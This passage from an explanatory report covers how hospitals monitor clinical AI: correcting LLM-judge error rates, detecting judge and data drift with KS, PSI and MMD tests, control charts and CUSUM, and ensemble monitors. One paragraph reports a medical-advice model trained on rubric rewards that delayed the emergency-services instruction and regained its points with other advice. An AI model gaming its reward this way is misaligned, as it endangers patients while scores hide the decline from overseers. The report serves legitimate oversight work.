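The judge's own figure of 12% is therefore much too low. The usual margin of error for 2,000 notes, about 1.4 points either way, also makes it look more certain than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that also allows for chance in measuring the judge's error rates. Fox and colleagues measured those rates on 293 notes with an omission and 112 complete ones, which gives an interval of about 3% to 31%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of complete notes. Testing the judge on ten times as many complete notes would narrow the interval to between 12% and 26%, but running it on more unlabelled notes would hardly help.

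The formula's denominator measures the judge's quality, from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. Dividing by 0.307 more than triples any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the denominator before trusting a corrected rate.

Fiedler also warns against applying a judge's error rates from one system to another. When the model Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its quality on this measure was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Using one model's rates to correct the results of both can make the worse model look like the better one, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. The hospital in the example would have to measure the judge's error rates on notes from its own scribe. Fox and colleagues found that the thresholds set on their test pairs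 did not carry over to notes from real products.

### When the judge becomes part of the system

A judge that only reports scores cannot change a note, but many teams act on the scores. They may let the judge block or rewrite drafts, choose the prompt with the highest score, or train the next model on the judge's verdicts. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the judge then becomes part of the treatment it was supposed to measure.

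An AI scribe might leave out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric does not cover follow-up advice, the note can still pass. A team that keeps choosing the highest-scoring prompt may then make this omission more common while the scores continue to improve. In a similar case, researchers trained a model to give medical advice and rewarded it for each rubric item it covered. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the lost points by adding other advice. Judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in the training, its answers became less appropriate than they had been before this training.

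Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want an independent test of every change based on a judge's assessments. Clinicians would compare the old and new systems on cases not used in development, without knowing which version they were reading. The amount of evidence required would depend on how much harm the change could do and how easily the team could reverse it. Nobody has yet shown that these proposed requirements are practical or that they prevent harm.

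### Has the judge changed, or the system?

A judge can change even if the hospital changes nothing, because its developer may update the underlying model and keep the same product name. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats four successive releases of the model MiniMax-M2 as four different judges. If the share of flagged notes rises after such an update, the scribe may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter.

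A fixed reference set can separate changes in the judge from changes in the scribe. The hospital keeps a collection of old notes with clinicians' labels and has the judge grade them again from time to time. Because the notes stay the same, a new version of the scribe cannot affect the result, and a clear shift in the verdicts means the judge has changed. A few differences are normal, since the judges in Fox and colleagues' tests gave the same verdict on the same note only 93.2% of the time. *Who Drifted* (2026), which develops a statistical test based on such a set, points out that the human labels must also remain valid. If the clinicians' standards change, the set needs new labels.

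But steady results on old notes do not show that the judge is reliable on new ones. Suppose all the reference notes come from face-to-face visits and the clinic starts offering telephone consultations. The judge could grade the old notes as before, yet approve every invented examination in the new ones. Clinicians have to read a sample of new notes to detect this. If they disagree with the judge more often than before, the cause could be the judge, the scribe or a change in the patients, and the reference set helps to narrow it down. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest tracking the disagreement rate on a control chart.

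The sample should include both notes that the judge accepted and notes that it rejected. In the example of 2,000 notes, the corrected estimate implies that about 378 have an omission. The judge would have caught 139 of these and missed 239, and about 101 of its 240 flags would be false alarms. Clinicians who read only the rejected notes would find the false alarms but none of the 239 missed omissions. Clinicians who read only the accepted notes would find omissions in about 14 of every 100, but would not learn that the judge had also rejected sound notes.

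The clinicians should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. If the review shows that the judge has become unreliable, switching it off may also be risky, because it may be the only safeguard against some unsafe notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise testing a fallback before the judge goes live.

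## How can a monitor tell that incoming data have changed?

Drift tests check whether the cases reaching a system have changed, often without ground truth. A fixed set of old notes can show that a judge has changed.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Here $x$ is what the system receives, such as an x-ray, and $y$ is the correct answer, such as "fracture". $P(x)$ describes how often each input arrives, $P(y)$ describes how common each answer is, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes how likely each answer is for a given input. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. It compares an earlier batch of data, $b_1$, with a later one, $b_2$.

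| Type | What differs | Clinical example | Visible without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P_{b_1}(x) \neq P_{b_2}(x)$ | A software update changes how a mammography machine renders its images | Yes |
| Prevalence shift | $P_{b_1}(y) \neq P_{b_2}(y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common during a pandemic | Only indirectly |
| Concept shift | $P_{b_1}(y \mid x) \neq P_{b_2}(y \mid x)$ | New guidelines change the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, so the same test result gets a different diagnosis | No |

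The mammography example comes from an evaluation that Rotalinti and colleagues cite. The update tripled the share of women whom an AI system recalled for further tests, although the AI itself had not changed.

A prevalence shift shows up in the system's outputs. The invented hip system flags 90% of fractures and 5% of other x-rays. If the share of x-rays with a fracture doubles from 10% to 20%, the share it flags rises from 13.5% to 22%, and the hospital can see this immediately. But a new scanner that raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14% would also raise the flagged share from 13.5% to 22%. The hospital cannot tell from the outputs alone whether more patients have fractures or the system is making more mistakes.

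A concept shift changes the correct answers but can leave the inputs and outputs unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) therefore stresses that a monitor without ground truth can detect only changes in the input distribution, $P(x)$.

Real events often combine several types of change. Vaccination against COVID-19 made the disease less common and also changed how likely an infected patient was to die. Any of these types can reduce accuracy, so a fall in accuracy does not identify which ones occurred.

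### The steps of a drift test

Most drift tests follow the same steps:

1. Choose a reference window, a set of cases from a time when the system was known to work.
2. Collect a current window, such as the last 30 days or the last 500 cases.
3. Calculate a distance between the two sets.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The threshold has to allow for chance, because two samples of the same kind of patient never match exactly. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation that sets such a threshold for credit scoring. The software draws many samples from the reference distribution, each the same size as the current window, and calculates the distance for each. It then sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of those distances exceed.

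#### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one measurement at a time, such as age. Its distance is

$$D = \max_z \left| F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{cur}}(z) \right|$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of cases with a value of $z$ or less. Suppose that 40% of the hip patients in the reference window are 70 or younger, compared with 55% in the current window, and that the gap is no wider at any other age. Then $D$ is 0.15. With 200 patients in each window, the usual 5% threshold is about 0.136, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 100 in each, the threshold is about 0.192 and it does not.

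With very large samples, the test flags changes that hardly matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a change that large would occur by chance only 0.15% of the time, so the test rejects the idea that nothing has changed, even though few bankers would rebuild a model over such a small difference.

#### The population stability index

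Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI) instead. A bank may have to wait 12 months to learn whether a new customer defaults, and the PSI gives it an early indication that its customers have changed. The bank divides a measurement into $k$ bands and calculates

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the share of reference cases in band $j$ and $P_j$ is the share of current cases. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. The formula works equally well for hip patients:

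| Age | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 65–80 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Over 80 | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.048 |

By the rule of thumb, this is no substantial change, but the rule ignores the number of patients, which strongly affects whether the difference could be due to chance. If nothing has changed and the reference window is large, the PSI multiplied by the number of current cases follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of bands. For three bands, this product exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. With 100 current patients the product is 4.8, which could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 it is 48, which is very unlikely to be. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) works through a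 similar case with 3,000 inputs. The PSI was 0.0611, well below the rule of thumb's cutoff for a substantial change, but the product was 183 against a threshold of 9.49.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten bands and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change, with an alarm limit of 0.2. The PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. The KS test raised them on less than one day in 30 at every sample size. A single daily test at the 5% level should average 1.5 days with false alarms, so the KS result is suspiciously low. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it.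 The study is therefore better evidence about the PSI than about the other tests.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) also concludes that fixed PSI limits indicate a need for a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that practitioners use these limits without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss changes. The PSI also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the windows.

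A significance test measures how certain a change is and a fixed limit checks how large it is, so neither is enough by itself. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss an alternative measure of size, the largest relative change in any band. In the hip example this is 33%, because the share of patients over 80 rises from 30% to 40%. A hospital could require a change to be both statistically significant and larger than a limit chosen for that system.

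#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing one measurement at a time can miss a change in how measurements go together. For example, the shares of women and of patients over 80 might both stay the same while the oldest patients go from mostly men to mostly women. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It starts from a similarity score for two cases $a$ and $b$, each described by a list of numbers:

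$$k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

The score is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. MMD then combines three averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{ref, ref}} + \overline{k}_{\text{cur, cur}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref, cur}}$$

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference window, 0.58 within the current window and 0.55 between the two, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. If the windows held the same kind of case, the result would be close to zero.

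A permutation test provides the threshold for deciding whether the data have changed. The software pools all the cases, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, typically hundreds of times. If the observed distance is 0.08 and 4 of 999 random divisions give a distance at least that large, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005.

MMD can miss a change in a single attribute because the unchanged attributes dilute it. When Singh added up to 20 years to people's ages in the census data and left the other 13 attributes unchanged, MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days.

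### Monitoring inputs, internal representations and outputs

Even a small x-ray image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 numbers, too many to compare one by one. Monitors therefore compress each image first, at one of several points in the system. An input monitor uses a separate network, such as an autoencoder, which learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. A representation monitor uses the numbers that the AI system itself calculates just before its answer. An output monitor uses only the final scores, so a hospital can apply it to a commercial product even when nothing else is accessible. Some tools combine several sources. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, which merges scanner metadata, the system's outputs and compressed images into a single measure of drift.

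In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many of these options on handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise, rotated images or removed part of one class, then counted how often each method detected the change. A KS test on each of the classifier's output scores, with a Bonferroni correction, performed best overall. It detected 19% of the changes with 10 images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones.

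### Chest x-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on a real change in incoming data. They used 239,235 chest x-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their model recognised 14 findings. From March 2020, x-rays showed a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, and fewer people came to hospital with other diseases.

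The researchers repeatedly drew 500 x-rays from each of two periods of about 30 days, separated by a 30-day gap. They applied MMD to a combination of compressed images and model outputs. The model's average AUC stayed roughly stable through the first wave, but the drift test raised an alarm after a delay. Some of the delay occurred because the test had to wait for enough x-rays while fewer patients were coming in.

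The stable AUC does not prove that the model remained safe. The model had no category for COVID-19, so the AUC measured only how well it ranked x-rays for the findings it had categories for. Software had extracted the ground truth from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients can make such labels less accurate too. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs can also push many more patients over a treatment threshold without changing their ranking. Some of the alarms may be false, because the researchers did not correct for repeated testing.

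Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by replacing between 5% and 50% of a set of 4,000 x-rays with x-rays from a single group of patients. They compared the altered sets with 4,000 ordinary x-rays. Replacing 5% with x-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65 or for inpatients. They could not explain the difference, but they see it as a possible inequity because a monitor may react sooner to changes that affect some groups than others.

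Sample size made a large difference. With 4,000 x-rays, the test detected an increase in male patients once the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample with men. With 500, it did not detect the increase even when they had replaced 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 x-rays, and by then an alarm could be too late to help.

### An alarm when no output has changed

A drift test can also react to changes that don't affect the system's answers. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two public chest x-ray models. They altered 2,000 x-rays in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and rotation, at three strengths each. One monitor applied MMD to a summary of the model's internal representation. Another applied it to the logits for five findings, which are the raw scores that the model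 converts into probabilities. Each test compared 200 reference x-rays with 200 altered ones.

The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered x-rays, each monitor gave only one or two false alarms in 30 trials per model, so a general tendency to raise alarms does not explain the difference.

The researchers next changed the representation in a way that could not affect any output. The last layer of each model turns 1,024 internal numbers, $h$, into scores, $z$, by a linear formula:

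$$z = Wh + c$$

where $W$ and $c$ are fixed after training. To see how $h$ can change without changing $z$, imagine a model with only two internal numbers, $u$ and $v$, and a single score, $2u - v$. Adding 1 to $u$ and 2 to $v$ leaves the score exactly as it was. With 1,024 internal numbers and only 18 scores, there are a great many such changes. Badea and colleagues applied one to each model at three sizes. The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times and the logit monitor never did.

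This intervention was algebraic, and no real scanner would produce exactly the same effect, but the altered x-rays came close. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by squared size, lay in directions that had no effect on the five scores.

Both models fell short of the study's own quality threshold, an average AUC of at least 0.75, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers kept them and limited their claims to what the monitors measure. The algebra holds for a model of any quality, but the alarm rates might differ for better models. A later exploratory test used two models that exceeded 0.75. For the changes that did not affect the scores, the result was the same, with the representation monitor raising six alarms and the logit monitor none.

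The logit monitor detected some changes that the representation monitor missed. The researchers tested six increases, each of which raised all five scores of the later models by a constant, using the smallest change in the representation that would do so. The logit monitor detected the four largest increases, while the representation monitor detected none.

Badea and colleagues also checked whether the size of each signal predicted how much a model's performance fell. For the Brier score, the change in the average predicted probability worked best, with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that assumed average harm. The representation signals did no better than the baseline. For loss of AUC, MMD on the representation did better, with an error 43% below the baseline, while the change in average probability had an error 63% above it. The AUC comparison was an additional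 analysis without significance tests, but it suggests that a hospital has to decide which kind of harm to predict before choosing a signal.

### Are drift alarms early warnings or noise?

Kore and colleagues regard drift alarms as early warnings. Ground truth can arrive months late or cost too much to collect continuously, so a hospital can use the alarms to decide when a new test is worth paying for. They argue that input monitoring helps even a hospital that checks a sample of cases every month. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. If the mix reverses, the true error rate rises from 11% to 19%, but the hospital will still measure about 11% in its monthly sample.

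A monitor that relies on outcomes can miss a decline in performance entirely. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an alarm based on actual errors came soon after performance began to fall if ground truth was available immediately, but never came within the simulated period under the long delays typical of mental-health outcomes. The simulation's input monitor also raised no alarm, even though the model had passed its estimated breaking point, so a hospital cannot treat the absence of a drift alarm as evidence of safety.

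The opposing view is that an alarm is false if the change that triggered it does no harm. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) objects that tests of the inputs react to benign changes. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in photographs of objects on a turntable. Their tests correctly detected the difference between pictures taken from one side and pictures taken from the other, but the classifier was just as accurate on both. A hospital that investigates many such alarms may start to ignore them. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (2025) reports that in one live laboratory service, none of the 26 alerts in six months came from a systematic shift.

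Some researchers therefore design tests to detect harmful changes in particular. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train a group of classifiers to agree on the training data but disagree on the new data. If the classifiers can disagree on many of the new cases, the training data do not determine the answers for those cases, which is a reason to doubt the deployed system's answers too.

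Whether an alarm counts as false depends on what counts as harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) labels a shift benign if accuracy changes by no more than about 4.8 percentage points, the limit it calculates for telling a real change from chance with 1,280 cases. The arrival of the invented bone clinic described earlier would be benign by that standard, because it raised the overall error rate by only 4 points. An alarm about it would therefore count as false, even though it could have led staff to the fault affecting Paget's patients.

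The dispute is easier to settle once each alarm has a proportionate response. Badea and colleagues suggest that an alarm from the representation alone should lead staff to check scanner settings, image processing and the mix of patients. Recalibrating or withdrawing the system would require further evidence, such as a change in the outputs, a fall in measured accuracy or a rule agreed in advance. Rabanser and colleagues offer an intermediate step. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then have experts label only the cases that look most typical of the new data. In their experiments, this approximated accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than cases. Drift alarms are most useful when the right answers are slow to arrive but experts can label a small sample. If the answers arrive within days, measuring accuracy directly is more informative.

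### Identifying the type of shift

The right repair depends on what has changed. If a disease has become more common, recalibrating the model's probabilities may be enough. If a new scanner has altered the images, the hospital may need software that makes them resemble the old ones, and recalibrating for prevalence could make the predictions worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, a paper for the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, propose a way to tell these cases apart without new ground truth:

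1. Compare the new cases with a labelled reference set, using KS tests on the outputs and MMD on features from a general-purpose image network. Continue only if something differs.
2. Estimate from the outputs how common the disease is among the new cases.
3. Resample the reference set to match. If the estimate is 20%, then 20% of the resampled cases should have the disease.
4. Compare the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, prevalence explains the shift. If it remains, the images themselves have changed.
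5. If the images have changed, compare the outputs again. If matching the prevalence has removed an earlier difference in the outputs, both prevalence and images have changed.

The method needs both kinds of test because output tests were better at detecting changes in prevalence, and feature tests were better at detecting changes in scanners or patients. On 1,000 chest x-rays, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applied to the features detected every change in scanner or sex ratio but only 65% of changes in prevalence, while the combination of tests detected nearly all the changes.

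With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts, and 75% of cases in which both prevalence and the sex ratio had changed. The images were real chest x-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, but the researchers created the shifts by choosing which images to include, so the changes were probably tidier than those in a working hospital.

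The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded information, such as the scanner model and the patient's age, to narrow down the cause. The method also has no category for concept shift. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease and the images stay the same, the method will detect no change.

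## How can a monitor tell that accuracy has fallen?

A drift test can show that the cases or the outputs have changed, but not that the system has become less accurate. To detect a loss of accuracy, a hospital has to compare the system's answers with ground truth and judge whether a bad month reflects a real decline or chance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) adapts the statistical tools that hospitals already use for quality control, many of which began in factories, for use with AI.

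### Control charts and cumulative sums

Quality control distinguishes two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation is predictable and unavoidable. If a system that forecasts blood pressure is supposed to be within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time, larger errors in the other 5% of forecasts are no reason for alarm. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as new treatment guidelines that alter how a patient's medication relates to later blood pressure.

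A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that common-cause variation should rarely cross. Suppose radiologists check 200 randomly chosen answers from the invented hip system each month. At its usual error rate of 5.5%, they will find 11 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The simplest type of control chart, the Shewhart chart, uses only the current month's result. With the conventional limit of three standard deviations above the average, it signals an alarm at 21 or more errors.

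This works well for a sudden, large failure but poorly for a smaller one that lasts. If the error rate rises to 8.5%, the average becomes 17 errors a month, and fewer than one month in five will reach 21. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects such changes sooner by adding up the excess from month to month:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

where $x_t$ is the number of errors in month $t$, $S_0$ is zero, and $k$ is an allowance that ordinary months should not exceed for long. A common choice for $k$ is halfway between the normal average and the average that the hospital wants to detect, here 14. The sum cannot go below zero, so a run of good months does not build up credit that would hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a chosen limit, in this example 9.

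In the following invented run, the error rate rises to 8.5% at the start of month 6.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 12 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Errors minus 14 | −2 | −5 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 13 |

The CUSUM passes its limit of 9 in month 9, although no single month comes near 21 errors. A limit of 5 would have triggered the alarm in month 7, but a lower limit produces more false alarms. The table shows the averages for this example, counting the month of the alarm in the delay and assuming the CUSUM is at zero when the error rate rises.

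| Rule for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 errors in one month | 23 years | 5.4 months |
| CUSUM of 9 | 29 years | 3.6 months |
| CUSUM of 5 | 4 years | 2.3 months |

A hospital that can't accept either the delay or the false alarms has to check more x-rays.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest separate charts for the inputs and for the relationship between inputs and outcomes, because a fall in accuracy does not show which type of shift caused it. In their simulation of a blood-pressure system, both the inputs and the relationship changed at the 30th patient, and the charts gave an alarm at the 35th. Staff would then look for the cause using a cause-and-effect diagram, which groups possible causes by type.

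### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Repeating a test over time increases the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many subgroups does. If a hospital runs a test at the 5% level on new data every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Pooling all the data collected so far makes the tests less independent, but ten tests on the growing pool still produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, and with enough tests a false alarm is practically certain.

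Sequential tests set their limits for the whole series of checks. One method, alpha spending, fixes the total chance of a false alarm and divides it over time. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to set the limits of a CUSUM chart. Suppose that a hospital accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over 20 months and divides it evenly. Software simulates 1,000 histories in which the system stays as accurate as before. It sets the first month's limit so that five histories cross it, removes those five, sets the second month's limit so that five more cross, and so on. After 20 months, 100 histories, or 10%, have crossed a limit.

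The guarantee depends on knowing how the system performed at the start. In simulations, the false-alarm rate exceeded its 10% target when the researchers had few cases from before monitoring began, and approached 10% as they added more. After a large simulated change, regularly updating the model delayed the median alarm by 80 patients, because the updates repaired some of the damage before the monitor had enough evidence of it. After a small change, the updates often repaired all the damage before the monitor could detect it, and fewer than half of the simulations produced an alarm.

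Another type of sequential test needs no end date and works like a bet against the claim that the error rate is still at most 5.5%. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and, to detect a rise to 8.5%, multiplies the stake by 0.085/0.055 for every error and by 0.915/0.945 for every correct answer. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the hospital checks. In the ten-month run above, the stake would have reached only about 10, so the stronger guarantee requires a longer wait. Dolin and colleagues recommend related "anytime-valid" methods for hospitals that run many monitors at once, on different measures and subgroups.

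### How large a fall should trigger an alarm?

Like a drift test, a test of accuracy can react to a change too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues therefore want each hospital to choose a tolerance, $\tau$, in advance and to test whether performance has fallen by more than that:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

where $M_0$ is performance before deployment and $M_1$ is performance now. The alarm requires strong evidence against $H_0$, the assumption that any fall is tolerable. They also propose a test against a fixed minimum standard, and another that looks for changes in which patients the system gets wrong.

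They describe the tolerance test as particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of that. Suppose the hip system's original error rate of 5.5% is known exactly and the tolerance is three percentage points. With 200 x-rays, the test gives an alarm only at 25 errors (12.5%) or more. Proving that the system is still good enough would require a non-inferiority test, like the one for Annalise CXR. The hip system would pass such a test only with ten errors or fewer. Even if its accuracy had not changed, that would happen in just 46% of months. Checking 500 x-rays would raise this to a little over 80%.

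Dolin and colleagues prefer hypothesis tests to three alternatives. Continual retraining needs a steady supply of correct answers, and a constantly changing model is hard to audit. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change has occurred, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods flag new cases that look unusual compared with old ones, but may do so only after performance has fallen.

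Dolin and colleagues' own proposal also has practical difficulties. The tests assume that the cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, which an outbreak or a gradual decline would violate. Statistics cannot determine how large a fall in accuracy is tolerable. The greatest obstacle is that every test of performance needs ground truth, as they acknowledge. They suggest having experts label the most informative cases, or using substitute labels such as billing codes, but the link between a substitute and the true outcome can itself change. Because their paper is a position paper, it shows that such tests are well defined but not that they would protect patients in a working hospital.

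### Getting the right answers

When ground truth arrives late, a hospital can also track an earlier outcome. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest measuring how well its scores predict five-day survival. This measure would be a poor substitute for a final evaluation, but an early warning can be less exact because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

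Selective checking can be more misleading than delay. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a test result often determines who gets a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Suppose only the 135 x-rays flagged by the invented hip system lead to a CT scan. The scans confirm 90 fractures, nobody discovers the ten that the system missed, and its sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 90%. If staff also scan a random tenth of the 865 other patients, they should find about one of the missed fractures. Each of these scanned patients represents ten, so counting each fracture found this way ten times gives the right sensitivity on average. This correction fails if doctors choose whom to scan, since they will probably choose the patients in most pain.

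The problem is worst when no human reads the case. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that autonomous reporting removes the human reports that discrepancy audits depend on. They think reports of harm are not enough on their own, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices. They propose that radiologists read a random selection of the x-rays that the AI has called normal. This could also help radiologists stay familiar with normal x-rays, which would otherwise disappear from their work.

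Nash and colleagues do not say how large the selection should be. If a radiologist reads $n$ randomly chosen x-rays and finds no misses, the hospital can rule out a miss rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p$ = 1%, that means 299 x-rays. But even a good system will occasionally miss something. In the test described earlier, ChestLink had clinically significant disagreements on 0.15% of the x-rays it called normal. If the true miss rate is 0.15%, a sample of 299 has a 36% chance of containing at least one miss, so the hospital should decide beforehand how many misses would justify an investigation.

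One way to detect a rise in the miss rate from 0.15% to 1% is to read 500 x-rays and investigate if three or more are misses. This rule would detect the rise 88% of the time and give a false alarm 4% of the time. Detecting a doubling to 0.3% with similar reliability would take reading about 6,000 x-rays and investigating at 15 or more misses. ChestLink called only 9,821 x-rays normal in that whole test, so radiologists would have had to read most of them again. These figures assume that the radiologist checking the sample catches every miss.

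### Using other models in place of ground truth

A monitor can also run several models on the same case and treat disagreement as a sign of a possible error. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built such a monitor, the Ensemble Monitoring Model, for AI that looks for bleeding in the brain. They trained five submodels on 18,370 CT scans, then compared the submodels' outputs with those of a commercial system on 2,919 other scans. The method needs only the commercial system's yes-or-no output, not access to its code.

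| | Commercial system right | Commercial system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The system was right on 91% of the scans with full agreement and on 65% of the rest, so agreement was informative. But all five submodels agreed with the system on 138 of its 592 errors (23%). Most of these scans showed either very subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled it, which caused both the commercial system and the submodels to err. A doctor who sees unanimous agreement could become more confident in a wrong answer.

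The researchers next estimated what would happen if radiologists took a second look at the least trustworthy answers. A positive answer was put in this group if no more than two submodels agreed with it, and a negative answer only if none did. The table compares the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms, meaning second looks at answers that were already right.

| Share of scans with bleeding | Positive answers: gain | Positive answers: false alarms | Negative answers: gain | Negative answers: false alarms |
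|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

For positive answers, the gain was larger than the false-alarm rate throughout. For negative answers, the gain and the false-alarm rate were about equal when 15% of scans showed bleeding, but at 5% the false-alarm rate was more than three times the gain. When bleeding is rare, almost every negative answer is already right, so a second look seldom finds an error.

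Comparing the two percentages directly assumes that an unnecessary look at a scan is as bad as a missed bleed. At 5%, the figures imply three or four unnecessary looks for each missed bleed found, which some hospitals might gladly accept. But the gains are calculated as if radiologists correct every error they are asked to recheck, so real gains would probably be smaller.

The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports, without giving figures, that the method performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data or differed between the training and test data. A hospital that relied on the submodels could therefore overlook errors in the same groups that the commercial system serves badly.

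The 2025 paper also proposes tracking agreement over time, so that an unusual fall would suggest a loss of accuracy, but it does not test this. This would have the same weakness as the individual checks, because a change that misled all six models in the same way would leave agreement high.

### When a correct warning looks false

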